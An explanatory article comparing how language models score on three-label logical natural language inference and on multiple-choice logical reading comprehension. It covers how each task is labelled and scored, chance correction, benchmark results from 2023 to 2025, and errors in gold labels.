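# Language models on logical natural language inference compared with reading comprehension

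## The two tasks and how they are scored

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a text and a statement, then decides whether, given the text, the statement must be true, must be false or could be either. Logical reading comprehension uses a more familiar exam format, with a short passage, a question about it and a handful of answer choices, all written to test reasoning rather than recall. Researchers use both tasks to test how well language models reason in ordinary language.

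Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* that the newly released GPT-4 did well on the best-known multiple-choice reading comprehension sets but, on the whole, clearly worse on NLI, although both tasks require working out how statements relate to one another. GPT-4 also did not reliably stick to the three labels permitted in NLI, and they inferred that it followed the instructions for reading comprehension better than those for NLI.

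### Premise, hypothesis and label

In NLI the given text is the premise, which can be a single sentence or several paragraphs, and the statement to judge is the hypothesis. The answer is one of three labels:

- entailment, if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true;
- contradiction, if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true;
- neutral, if the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out.

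Some datasets call these True, False and Unknown (or Uncertain). The answer that a dataset counts as correct is the gold label.

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) puts the same definitions in symbols. S stands for the premises, H for the hypothesis, ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not". The label is True if S ⊨ H, False if S ⊨ ¬H, and Unknown if neither holds. The premises must be consistent, because inconsistent premises entail every statement and its negation, which would make an item both True and False. Negating the hypothesis swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged. Unknown is hard to establish partly because it is the only label that depends on two failures of proof, one for H and one for ¬H.

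Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, trace the three-way scheme to the fourth round of the Recognizing Textual Entailment research challenges, in 2008. Two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, later made it standard. Exam writers independently developed a similar scheme. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Inference in Context*, built the ConTRoL dataset from verbal reasoning tests for police recruits, medical applicants and corporate hires. Candidates answer "true", "false" or "cannot say", and these answers convert directly into the three labels.

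### Multiple-choice items

A logical reading comprehension item has a passage, a question and four or five options, exactly one of which is correct. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 such items from China's national civil service examination, translated into English. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools, and from practice exams. These items originally had five options, but Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each at random to stay within fair use. AR-LSAT, a set of ordering and grouping puzzles from the LSAT, keeps all five.

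A reading comprehension question need not be about what follows from the passage, and most in ReClor are not. Yu and colleagues sorted the test questions into 17 types, and only 4.6% require the reader to identify a logical implication of the passage. Adding questions about the main conclusion (3.6%) or the best-supported statement (5.6%) brings the total to under 14%. Much larger shares require the reader to find a flaw in an argument, an assumption it needs, or a fact that would weaken it.

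In one of their examples, drivers who always use headlights where they are optional in good visibility have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory does not reduce collisions overall. The question is which option best resolves the discrepancy, and the correct option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it. The passage does not entail this option, which would be neutral as an NLI hypothesis.

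Some exam material is used for both tasks. *LogiQA 2.0*, a later and larger version of the civil service set, has a multiple-choice part and an NLI part, and researchers still use the two together. For example, *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) tests models on 500 items from each. The NLI part has only two labels, for whether or not the premises support a conclusion, so not every dataset called "NLI" has three.

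### One passage in both forms

Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *GLoRE*, a collection of 12 reasoning datasets, print an item about a seminar with 18 participants. The passage gives three facts:

1. At least five young teachers are female.
2. At least six female teachers are over middle age.
3. At least seven young women are teachers.

The reader has to pick the conclusion that follows:

- A. Some of the young teachers are men.
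- B. Some of the young women do not teach.
- C. There are at least 11 young teachers.
- D. At least 13 of the teachers are women.

The answer is D. Fact 3 gives seven young female teachers and fact 2 gives six who are over middle age. Nobody can be in both groups, so the total is thirteen. Fact 1 adds nothing, since the seven young female teachers already include its five. Adding those five to the six by mistake gives eleven, which is option C.

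To turn the item into NLI, keep the passage as the premise and present one statement at a time.

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 13 of the teachers are women. | entailment | Seven young ones and six older ones make 13. |
| There are at least 11 young teachers. | neutral | The other five participants could all be young men who teach, which makes 12 young teachers. They could also all be older, which leaves seven. |
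| Six of the participants are men. | contradiction | Thirteen women out of 18 leave room for five men at most. |

The third hypothesis is not one of the exam's options, and none of them could replace it. Options A and B are also neutral. A is true if one of the remaining five is a young man who teaches, B is true if one of them is a young woman who doesn't, and both are false if all five are older men. So all three wrong answers might be true. A candidate can pick D without deciding whether C is false or merely unsupported, but the correct answer in the NLI version depends on that distinction.

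### What the text leaves out

The neutral label for "at least 11 young teachers" depends on the open-world assumption, under which anything the premises do not settle is unknown. Three-label NLI normally adopts this assumption. The passage mentions no male teachers, so a reader who took it as a complete list would count seven young teachers and call the statement false. That reader would be making the closed-world assumption, under which anything one cannot derive from the premises counts as false.

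*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a software service. A service may go live if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that Service F passed its unit tests but contains nothing about approval. The claim that Service F may go live is therefore unknown on the open-world reading and false on the closed-world reading. The local closed-world assumption is an intermediate rule that treats missing facts as false only for the kinds of fact that someone has declared complete. If the approvals list is declared complete but the list of services allowed to go live is not, it is false that Service F has approval, but whether it may go live remains unknown.

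Models sometimes confuse these conventions, even when the prompt states which one applies. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 192 scenarios in which the right answer changes with the rule, and counted a scenario as solved only if a model got it right under all three rules. Llama 4 Maverick solved 99% of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro 77% and Llama 4 Scout 18%. Most NLI prompts are less explicit. GLoRE's prompt, for example, defines neutral as the answer when one cannot determine truth or falsity "without further information", which implies an open world without stating it.

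Some datasets grouped with logical NLI use the closed-world rule and have only two labels. The usual example is RuleTaker, a set of machine-written facts and rules in simplified English. A model that learns from such data to answer "false" when it finds no proof would be wrong to do the same on a three-label test.

### Strict entailment and what a sensible reader infers

Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish three standards for how closely a hypothesis must follow from a premise. Formal entailment depends only on sentence structure: "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall", whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. Semantic entailment also depends on the meanings of the words, so "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight". The seminar answer requires semantic entailment, because the sum of 13 follows only if "young" excludes "over middle age". A program that treated the two as arbitrary predicates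 could not rule out that the six older women are among the seven young ones, and it would label option D neutral.

The third standard is implicature, what a speaker suggests without strictly committing to it. Here the labels really do come apart:

- Premise: Some students managed to pass the exam.
- Hypothesis: Some students did not pass the exam.

Strictly, this is neutral, because the premise would still be true if every student had passed. But hardly anyone would say "some students managed to pass" about a class in which all of them had, so an ordinary reader accepts the hypothesis. In 2006 the computational linguist Christopher Manning argued that labels should follow that reader's judgment. His standard, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote, was "what a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text", as judged by careful people who are specifically not semanticists. Arkoudas and Batzoglou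 are wary of this standard because people make systematic reasoning errors, and a model could score well on such labels by reproducing them.

Labels based on intuitive judgment also require agreement about what the sentences refer to. If one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and another describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic, the second contradicts the first if both describe the same sinking, but the label is neutral if there may have been two boats. The SNLI paper, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), treats this ambiguity as a serious source of indeterminate labels in earlier datasets. According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), MultiNLI annotators agreed about as often as SNLI annotators after some trial and error with the instructions. The annotators then shared a convention,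 but a model prompted only to judge what "follows logically" has to guess which convention they used.

Exam questions follow the strict standard more closely, but their labels can also be wrong. One ConTRoL premise describes ten new television shows: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news-magazines. By January, seven remain, including all five sitcoms. The hypothesis that at least one cancelled show was a drama is correctly labelled entailment, because three non-sitcoms were cancelled and at most two of them were news-magazines. The hypothesis that no drama stayed on the air has the gold label contradiction, but it should be neutral because the two remaining non-sitcoms could both be news-magazines. A model that reasons correctly loses a point there, and disputes over gold labels go well beyond single errors of this kind.

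### Correcting for guessing

Both tasks are scored by accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets 25% with four options and 33% with three labels.

The usual correction follows from a simple model of a test-taker. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the items and picks at random among the k possible answers on the rest. Its accuracy a is then s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the chance-corrected score:

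s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Blind guessing scores 0 on average, and answering everything correctly scores 1. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score, as low as −1/2 with three options and −1/3 with four. *None of the Others* (2025) uses this formula, which it calls Cohen's kappa, to compare exam subjects with three and four options. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) uses it to average over question formats with two and three. When the number of options varies within a dataset, the correction can be applied to each item separately. *MuseBench* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong one on an item with k options, then averages these scores.

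The effect is easiest to see with one accuracy held fixed.

| Possible answers (k) | Accuracy from blind guessing | Corrected score at 60% accuracy | Accuracy needed for a corrected score of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 75% |
| 3 (NLI labels) | 33% | 0.40 | 67% |
| 4 (LogiQA, ReClor) | 25% | 0.47 | 62.5% |
| 5 (AR-LSAT) | 20% | 0.50 | 60% |

A model that can answer the same share of questions on both tasks without guessing should therefore get a higher raw accuracy on three-label NLI than on four-option reading comprehension. If a model's raw accuracy is lower on NLI, correcting for chance always widens the gap.

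The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly, which models may not do. If half the items in a three-label set were entailments, a program that always answered "entailment" would get 50% and a corrected score of 0.25 without reading anything. On four-option items, a model that can rule out two options and guesses at random between the others also gets 50% on average, for a corrected score of 0.33, but some of that credit is for real reasoning. The correction also doesn't adjust for difficulty, so two corrected scores can differ because one exam is harder than the other, whatever the format.

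## Benchmark scores on the two tasks, 2023 to 2026

In the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Liu and colleagues ran the tests that drew attention to the gap. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on five reading comprehension datasets and six NLI datasets. Both models are long out of date, but the team's later comparisons reuse the same datasets and many of the same figures, so any flaws in the 2023 results carry over into them.

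### GPT-4's scores in April 2023

The team sent every item through OpenAI's programming interface with a fixed instruction. For reading comprehension, the model had to return the letter of an option. For NLI, the instruction defined entailment, contradiction and neutral each time, and the model had to return "e", "c" or "n". As a baseline, the team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, by training it further on labelled examples. They also reported the average scores of human test-takers.

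| Dataset | Task | Items | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | reading | 500 | 87.20% | 55.01% | 63% |
| LogiQA 2.0, English | reading | 1,572 | 72.25% | 48.76% | 86% |
| LogiQA 2.0, Chinese | reading | 1,594 | 70.56% | 35.64% | 88% |
| LogiQA, new questions from 2022 | reading | 1,354 | 58.49% | 33.22% | 83% |
| AR-LSAT | reading | 230 | 33.48% | 23.14% | 56% |
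| MED | NLI | 5,382 | 89.42% | 46.83% | 91% |
| ConjNLI | NLI | 623 | 72.71% | 38.94% | 89% |
| MNLI | NLI | 9,815 | 64.08% | 90.02% | 98% |
| TaxiNLI | NLI | 10,071 | 60.08% | 49.91% | 97% |
| ConTRoL | NLI | 805 | 56.40% | 48.76% | 87% |
| HELP | NLI | 35,891 | 46.01% | 39.47% | 81% |

MNLI is short for MultiNLI, the large crowd-written dataset, and TaxiNLI adds annotations to some of its pairs. ConjNLI tests words like "and", "or" and "nor". MED and HELP test monotonicity, the rules for swapping a word for a more general or more specific one.

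The comparison that drew attention is between two reading comprehension benchmarks, LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor, and three natural language inference benchmarks, ConTRoL, TaxiNLI and HELP. Correcting for chance widens the gap. GPT-4's corrected scores are 0.63 on LogiQA 2.0 and 0.83 on ReClor, but only 0.40 on TaxiNLI and 0.35 on ConTRoL. Its scores on LogiQA 2.0 and TaxiNLI are 12 points apart in raw accuracy and 23 after the correction.

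People show the opposite pattern, scoring higher on ConTRoL than on ReClor. GPT-4 beat the human average on ReClor by 24 points and trailed it on ConTRoL by 31, so the NLI items were not simply harder questions. The human figures are rough, though. The ConTRoL average comes from four people, two postgraduate students and two with doctorates, whom Liu and colleagues recruited to answer 300 items. Models had scored poorly on ConTRoL from the start. The best result in 2020 came from BART, another pre-trained language model, which reached 56.34% after fine-tuning on ConTRoL and 60.95% when the team first trained it on three other NLI datasets. GPT-4 roughly matched BART's 56.34% without any such training.

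ConTRoL is also only partly a test of logic. In its test set, 36.2% of items are classed as logical reasoning and 32.6% as information integration (finding and combining facts from several paragraphs). BART scored 43.20% on the logical reasoning items and 43.39% on the information integration items. Premises average 452 words, and BART's accuracy fell from 65% on those under 500 words to 40% on those over 3,000. Part of that drop occurred because BART read at most 512 tokens (word fragments) and never saw the end of a long premise. GPT-4 could read premises of these lengths in full, but it still had to search much longer texts in ConTRoL than in a typical exam question.

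### The sets that break the pattern

GPT-4 scored highest on MED, an NLI dataset (89.42%), and lowest on AR-LSAT, a reading comprehension dataset (33.48%, where blind guessing gives 20%). It scored about the same on the NLI dataset ConjNLI as on the reading comprehension dataset LogiQA 2.0. Its simple average across datasets was 64.4% for reading comprehension and 64.8% for NLI. Corrected for guessing, the averages were 0.54 for reading comprehension and 0.47 for NLI, with every NLI dataset treated as a three-way choice.

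The equality depends on GPT-4's AR-LSAT score, which the same team has also reported as 73.12%. With that higher score, the reading comprehension average rises to 72.3%, more than seven points above the natural language inference average.

The higher figure is probably more reliable. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 averaged 66.34% over the 12 datasets of GLoRE, their later collection. With 33.48% on AR-LSAT and its scores on ten other datasets, GPT-4 would have needed slightly over 100% on RuleTaker, the remaining one, to reach that average. The original prompt may explain the lower figure, because it listed four options, A to D, whereas AR-LSAT questions have five. The team doesn't say whether it adapted the prompt, but if it used the wording unchanged, GPT-4 could not have answered correctly when the answer was E.

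GPT-4 scored 14 points lower on the newer LogiQA questions than on the older ones, although both come from the same civil service exam. People scored only three points lower. One possible reason is that GPT-4's training data included some of the older questions or discussions of them. That would inflate its scores on well-known exam sets and exaggerate the gap with NLI. It cannot explain the whole gap, because ConTRoL also comes from practice tests that anyone can find online and MNLI has been public since 2017, yet GPT-4 did poorly on both.

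### Was the weakness about logic?

GPT-4 scored low even on NLI that needs little deduction. On MNLI, it got 64.08% and RoBERTa got 90.02%, although GPT-4 had beaten RoBERTa in reading comprehension by 23 points on LogiQA 2.0 and by 32 on ReClor. Weak deduction therefore does not explain GPT-4's low NLI scores.

RoBERTa was trained on MNLI's 393,000 labelled pairs, enough for a small model to learn how the annotators distinguished neutral from contradiction. GPT-4 had only the definitions in its prompt, which limited contradiction to hypotheses that are "logically false", a stricter standard than the annotators' everyday judgment.

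A TaxiNLI item that Liu and colleagues print shows how the two standards conflict. In the premise, someone tells a friend that he is right but that the jury may or may not see it that way. The hypothesis is that the speaker thinks the jury would pick up on it. The gold label is contradiction, presumably because a speaker who is unsure about the jury isn't confident that it would. Under the prompt's definition, neutral is at least as good an answer, since "may or may not" leaves the jury's reaction open.

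TaxiNLI is closer to a labelled sample of MNLI than to a logic test. According to the dataset's page by Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020), 7,728 of its 10,071 pairs come from MNLI's development data and the rest from its training data. The annotators tagged each pair with the kinds of knowledge or reasoning it needs, which include vocabulary, grammar and world knowledge as well as logic. GPT-4 scored four points lower on TaxiNLI than on MNLI, but the two sets are too similar for this to be a sign of logical difficulty, as Liu and colleagues took it to be. Harder items don't explain RoBERTa's drop from 90.02% on MNLI to 49.91% on TaxiNLI either. The drop more likely reflects different training.

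The team's manual tests, in which they typed about a hundred items per dataset into the ChatGPT website and read the replies, also contradict the idea. GPT-4 got 80 of 106 TaxiNLI items right (75%) and 68 of 100 MNLI items (68%), so the supposedly more logical set was easier here.

GPT-4's scores also depended on how the team collected the answers. On TaxiNLI, the hand-tested score was 15 points above the automated one, more than sampling error should produce if the items were a random selection. On MED, the hand-tested score was 14 points lower, with 72 of 95 correct. A GPT-4 score from this evaluation could therefore move by about 15 points depending on the setup, which is more than the raw gap between LogiQA 2.0 and TaxiNLI. Because the differences run in both directions, they don't show that automated scoring was unfair to NLI in general.

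GPT-4 may have lost points on NLI because it did not use the labels consistently. An automated scorer that expects one of three letters will probably mark a correct judgment in another form as wrong, and the team does not report how often this happened. When the team gave GPT-4 20 ConTRoL items in a single conversation, without feedback on its answers, it got 13 right. With a new conversation for each item, it got seven. On 20 of the newer LogiQA questions, it got nine and five right, respectively. The benefit of a single conversation was therefore not limited to NLI, but 20 items per task are too few for a firm conclusion.

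These runs are weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do when it reasoned at length, because the standard instructions asked for an answer letter. The team tried the prompt "Let's think step by step" only on reading comprehension, where it raised the number of correct answers from 54 to 61 out of 112.

### HELP, MED and the direction of an inference

HELP was GPT-4's worst NLI set and MED its best, although largely the same researchers built both and both test monotonicity. One of HELP's pairs shows how this kind of inference works:

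- Premise: Tom bought some Mexican sunflowers for Mary.
- Hypothesis: Tom bought some flowers for Mary.

The hypothesis follows because every Mexican sunflower is a flower. If the two sentences are swapped, the answer becomes neutral, since Tom may have bought roses. The word "some" creates an upward context, in which a specific term can be replaced with a more general one.

Replacing "some" with "no" reverses the direction of entailment. "Tom bought no flowers" entails "Tom bought no Mexican sunflowers", but the converse fails. In this downward context, a more specific term can replace a general one. Putting the negated phrase inside an "if" clause reverses the direction again. "If Tom bought no sunflowers, Mary was upset" entails "If Tom bought no flowers, Mary was upset", because buying no flowers includes buying no sunflowers. To label such a pair, a reader has to know which term is more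 general and count how many times the direction has reversed.

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) used a program to set the gold labels in *HELP*. They started from sentences with a detailed grammatical analysis and located words such as "every", "no" and "if". The program then worked out the direction of entailment at each position, replaced a noun or verb with a broader or narrower one from the dictionary database WordNet or dropped a modifier, and assigned the label by rule. They created a further pair by swapping the premise and hypothesis.

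This procedure produces only two labels, entailment and neutral. The gold-label column in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, *help nli*, also has two values. But the 2023 prompt offered three labels, and GLoRE's list of datasets also gives HELP three. GPT-4 would therefore have been marked wrong whenever it answered "contradiction" on HELP.

GPT-4's 46.01% on HELP, corrected for chance, would be 0.19 if the task had three labels, which is weak but better than guessing. HELP has only two labels, so the corrected score is −0.08, which is worse than guessing. A model that understood nothing would do as well, so the low score alone doesn't show how GPT-4 failed.

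Many HELP items are also odd English. Yanaka and colleagues judged 146 of a random sample of 500 pairs (29%) to be unnatural. One pair has the premise "You have no driving happening" and the hypothesis "You have no driving experience". WordNet lists experience as a kind of happening, so the hypothesis follows by the rule, but the premise doesn't make sense. The researchers kept such pairs because they were building extra training data, where some noise does little harm, but Liu and colleagues then used the set as a test.

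Unlike HELP, MED was filtered using human judgments. For *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues paid crowd workers to make part of a sentence more specific, which gave 15,339 pairs. The rule again supplied the labels, but three other workers then judged each pair and could mark it "unnatural". All three agreed with the rule's label on only 3,354 pairs, about 22%, and the researchers built the crowd-written part of MED from those. They added 1,314 problems from linguistics publications and two older test suites.

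MED has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, in nearly equal numbers (2,715 and 2,667), so GPT-4's 89.42% accuracy becomes 0.79 when corrected for chance. The five NLI models that Yanaka and colleagues tested in 2019 all scored below 55%. GPT-4 could clearly handle monotonicity when the sentences were natural and people agreed with the labels, so most of the 43-point gap between MED and HELP must have another cause. Noisy items and the extra third label are the obvious candidates, but nobody has separated their effects.

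### Figures that do not add up

The AR-LSAT score is not the only figure in this line of work that needs care.

- RoBERTa's 90.02% stands under MNLI in the 2023 evaluation and under NaN-NLI, a set of 259 items about negation, in GLoRE. MNLI is the plausible home. In the 2020 ConTRoL paper the same team lists 85.9% for BERT, an earlier model of the same family, and 92.0% for the best system on MNLI. In GLoRE, Liu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa did so well on NaN-NLI by learning superficial patterns, but they may be explaining a copying error.
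- RoBERTa's 48.76% appears under both LogiQA 2.0 and ConTRoL. The 2020 figure for RoBERTa on ConTRoL was 45.90%.
- RoBERTa's AR-LSAT score is 23.14% in the 2023 evaluation and 30.90% in GLoRE.
- In GLoRE the team describes its ConTRoL test as the logical reasoning portion only. Yet it has 805 items, the size of the entire test set, when the logical portion would be about 290.
- The 2023 evaluation describes giving ChatGPT one solved example with each item. GLoRE presents what seem to be the same scores as zero-shot results, meaning results without examples.

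These problems weaken comparisons with the RoBERTa baseline, except on MNLI, where outside results support RoBERTa's score. They don't undermine the main GPT-4 scores, which agree between the two publications except on AR-LSAT.

### Reasoning models and GLoRE

The April 2025 version of GLoRE adds three reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 mini, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team. QwQ-32B had the highest average of any model tested, 78.95%, compared with 75.14% for DeepSeek R1 and 66.34% for GPT-4.

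| Dataset | Task | GPT-4 (2023) | QwQ-32B (2025) | QwQ-32B, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | reading | 87.20% | 93.76% | 0.92 |
| AR-LSAT | reading | 33.48% or 73.12% | 92.35% | 0.90 |
| LogiQA, 2022 questions | reading | 58.49% | 86.30% | 0.82 |
| LogiQA 2.0, English | reading | 72.25% | 85.70% | 0.81 |
| TaxiNLI | NLI | 60.08% | 81.96% | 0.73 |
| HELP | NLI | 46.01% | 61.53% | 0.23 with two labels, 0.42 with three |

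Scores on exam questions had little room left to improve. QwQ-32B did as well on the 2022 LogiQA questions as on the older ones, whereas GPT-4 had done worse on the newer ones, which hinted at memorization. QwQ-32B may still have memorized both sets, because by 2025 the newer questions had also been public for a few years.

On TaxiNLI, QwQ-32B scored 22 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 12 points lower on TaxiNLI than on LogiQA 2.0, while QwQ-32B scored only four points lower. The order reversed for o1 mini, which scored 81.41% on TaxiNLI and 69.35% on LogiQA 2.0. On HELP, which is also an NLI set, o1 mini reached only 63.69%, just ahead of QwQ-32B.

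Liu and colleagues attribute the HELP scores to difficulty with "fine-grained entailment analysis" and suggest that even the best models struggle with monotonicity. This explanation is hard to accept given how HELP was made and that GPT-4 had already scored 89% on MED, the better-made test of the same skill. GLoRE does not include MED, so its results don't show whether the newer models struggle with monotonicity or only with HELP's labels.

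The team also added solved examples to the prompt, but only for the older models. Five examples from the same dataset raised GPT-4's average across GLoRE from 66.34% to 75.83%. The team regards the improvement as adaptation to surface patterns rather than better reasoning. For NLI, such adaptation may be much of what a model needs, since a few solved examples can quickly show how a dataset uses "neutral". The published averages combine all the tasks, so they don't show whether NLI gained more than reading comprehension.

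### Seven reasoning models on LogiEval

In May 2025, Liu, Ding and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same models on both formats in a single benchmark. Their paper, *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, introduced LogiEval, a set of 6,235 exam questions from sources including law and business school admission tests, bank recruitment tests and the Chinese civil service exam. More than half (3,402) are textual entailment, an older name for NLI, with three possible answers. Another 1,354 are argument analysis, the four-option format of LogiQA and ReClor.

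| Model | Argument analysis | Textual entailment | Difference in points | Chance-corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 89.90% | 78.48% | 11.4 | 0.87 and 0.68 |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 88.22% | 77.81% | 10.4 | 0.84 and 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.19% | 77.50% | 10.7 | 0.84 and 0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.72% | 82.72% | 5.0 | 0.84 and 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 87.01% | 75.20% | 11.8 | 0.83 and 0.63 |
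| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 85.70% | 79.55% | 6.2 | 0.81 and 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.20% | 83.77% | −2.6 | 0.75 and 0.76 |

Six of the seven models scored 5 to 12 points lower on textual entailment than on argument analysis. DeepSeek R1 scored slightly higher on entailment, though its two scores are nearly the same after correcting for chance. R1 was the best model on textual entailment and the worst on argument analysis, so a lack of general ability does not fully explain why entailment items are hard.

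The gap persisted in reasoning models but was smaller than the worst 2023 comparisons suggested. GPT-4's scores on ReClor and ConTRoL had been 31 points apart, while the widest difference in LogiEval is under 12. The samples are large enough to rule out chance for most of the models, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the two formats come from different exams, on different topics, written for different candidates. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' success at argument analysis partly to overfitting to multiple-choice questions, meaning that models have practised this format so much that their scores overstate their reasoning, but LogiEval doesn't test this explanation.

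LogiEval-Hard contains the 1,617 questions that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got wrong in at least two of three attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 65.40% on the argument analysis items in this subset and 28.00% on the 982 textual entailment items. The second score is a clue about the labels because it is below the 33% expected from random guessing.

Random guessing over this many items would score close to chance, so Gemini's below-chance score means it was choosing particular wrong answers, and often, it seems, the same ones as the small model. Either the two models share a misunderstanding, or their answer is sometimes defensible and the exam key is wrong or uses a different convention. The overall scores can't distinguish these explanations. Selecting items that one model got wrong also favours mislabelled questions, because a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong on them,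 so the subset should contain a higher proportion of them than the full benchmark.

The paper's instructions for its human annotators show how easily such labels can be wrong. They list "Penguins fly" as an invalid conclusion from "All birds fly". Real penguins don't fly, but they are birds, so the conclusion follows from the premise. The mistake confuses what is true with what follows, which is the confusion NLI items are supposed to detect. It need not have affected any score, because LogiEval's gold labels came from the exam keys.

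Liu and colleagues write that Gemini also failed on 82.3% of the questions the small model got wrong in LogiEval-Hard, but this figure is incorrect. Gemini's accuracy on the subset was 37.97%, so it failed on 62%.

### Late 2026

A search in December 2026 found no three-label NLI scores for the strongest current models. Newer three-label datasets exist, such as *JustLogic* (2025), a set of generated arguments in which surface cues partly reveal which items are Uncertain. But the published results on the datasets in this section stop at models from the first half of 2025, which are now several generations old.

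The closest recent result concerns syllogisms, two-premise arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The models tested in LogiEval scored only 52% to 73% on them. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 all 256 forms of syllogism and asked whether the statements in each could be true together. When the syllogisms were posed in ordinary words, GPT-5 answered 255 of the 256 correctly. It was also asked to support each decision with a diagram, and in 16 of the 255 correct cases the supporting explanation was wrong. The result suggests that simple deduction was no longer the obstacle, but this is a yes-or-no task on very short texts, so it is weak evidence of whether GPT-5 would separate neutral from contradiction in a long premise.

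Evidence from mathematics points the same way. In November 2026, an AI research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, and the proof checker Lean certified the proof, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* Unlike a model labelling one item, a research system can try many approaches and discard the failures, but a general inability to deduce is now an unlikely explanation for any remaining gap.

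## What each task requires of a reasoner

The two tasks use deduction differently, even if deduction is no longer the main difficulty. An NLI label depends on whether the premise entails the hypothesis and whether it contradicts it, whereas a test-taker can answer a reading comprehension question by comparing the options and choosing the best one.

### Two questions behind the three labels

In logical natural language inference, a reasoner must decide whether the premise P entails the hypothesis h and whether P entails its denial, not-h. Neutral means that P entails neither.

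Arkoudas and Batzoglou define entailment through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A premise P entails a hypothesis h if h is true in every world where P is true, keeping the meanings of the words fixed. One world where P is true and h is false is therefore enough to show that P does not entail h. Showing that an item is neutral takes two worlds where P is true, one where h is true and one where h is false.

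*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) gives the premise "She didn't promise to help him" and the neutral hypothesis "She promised not to help him". If she promised not to help, both sentences are true. If she made no promise, the premise is true and the hypothesis is false. To separate entailed hypotheses from neutral ones, the annotators added a doubt to the premise, such as "but I am not sure whether...". If the result sounded natural, the hypothesis was neutral.

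A reasoner can list every possible situation when the statements are simple. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested models on short inferences about a wedding. One of its sentences, "if Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was too," is enough for a small truth table.

| Situation | Mary was there | Sue was there | The "if" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
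| Both went | true | true | true |
| Only Mary went | true | false | false |
| Only Sue went | false | true | true |
| Neither went | false | false | true |

The sentence rules out only the case where Mary went without Sue. Adding another premise rules out more cases, and the label depends on which cases remain.

| Added premise | Hypothesis | Situations left | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary was there. | Sue was there. | both went | entailment |
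| Sue was not there. | Mary was there. | neither went | contradiction |
| Sue was there. | Mary was there. | both went, or only Sue | neutral |
| Mary was not there. | Sue was there. | only Sue went, or neither | neutral |

The truth table treats "if" as the material conditional, which is true whenever the "if" part is false. Holliday and colleagues point out that hardly any philosopher or linguist accepts this as the meaning of the English word. The four labels above hold on other accounts of "if" too, but when a hypothesis contains "if", its label can depend on the account. On the material reading, "Mary was not at the wedding" entails "If Mary was at the wedding, Sue was too", which most readers would probably call neutral. A dataset that takes its gold labels from a logic program could therefore mark a sensible answer wrong.

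### How hard each label is to establish

The number of situations doubles with every extra yes-or-no fact, so ten facts give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Listing them all soon becomes impractical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), a program can instead show that P entails h by building a step-by-step proof, or by showing that P and not-h are inconsistent.

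The inconsistency method turns each of the two questions into a satisfiability check. A set of statements is satisfiable if some situation makes all of them true.

| Label | P together with h | P together with not-h |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | satisfiable | unsatisfiable |
| contradiction | unsatisfiable | satisfiable |
| neutral | satisfiable | satisfiable |

Because the premises are consistent, finding that they are unsatisfiable with either h or its negation settles the label, while neutral requires checking both. Neutral still isn't necessarily the hardest label, at least in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". A neutral label can be verified by checking that the premises hold in two given situations, one where h is true and one where it is false, whereas verifying entailment requires a proof or ruling out every situation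 in which h is false.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that most of the language models they tested called nearly every formula satisfiable. They then built pairs of formulas by making one small edit to an unsatisfiable formula, such as changing "x" to "not x", so that it became satisfiable. A model got credit only for judging both formulas in a pair correctly, so one that always answered "satisfiable" would score zero on pairs despite being right about half the formulas.

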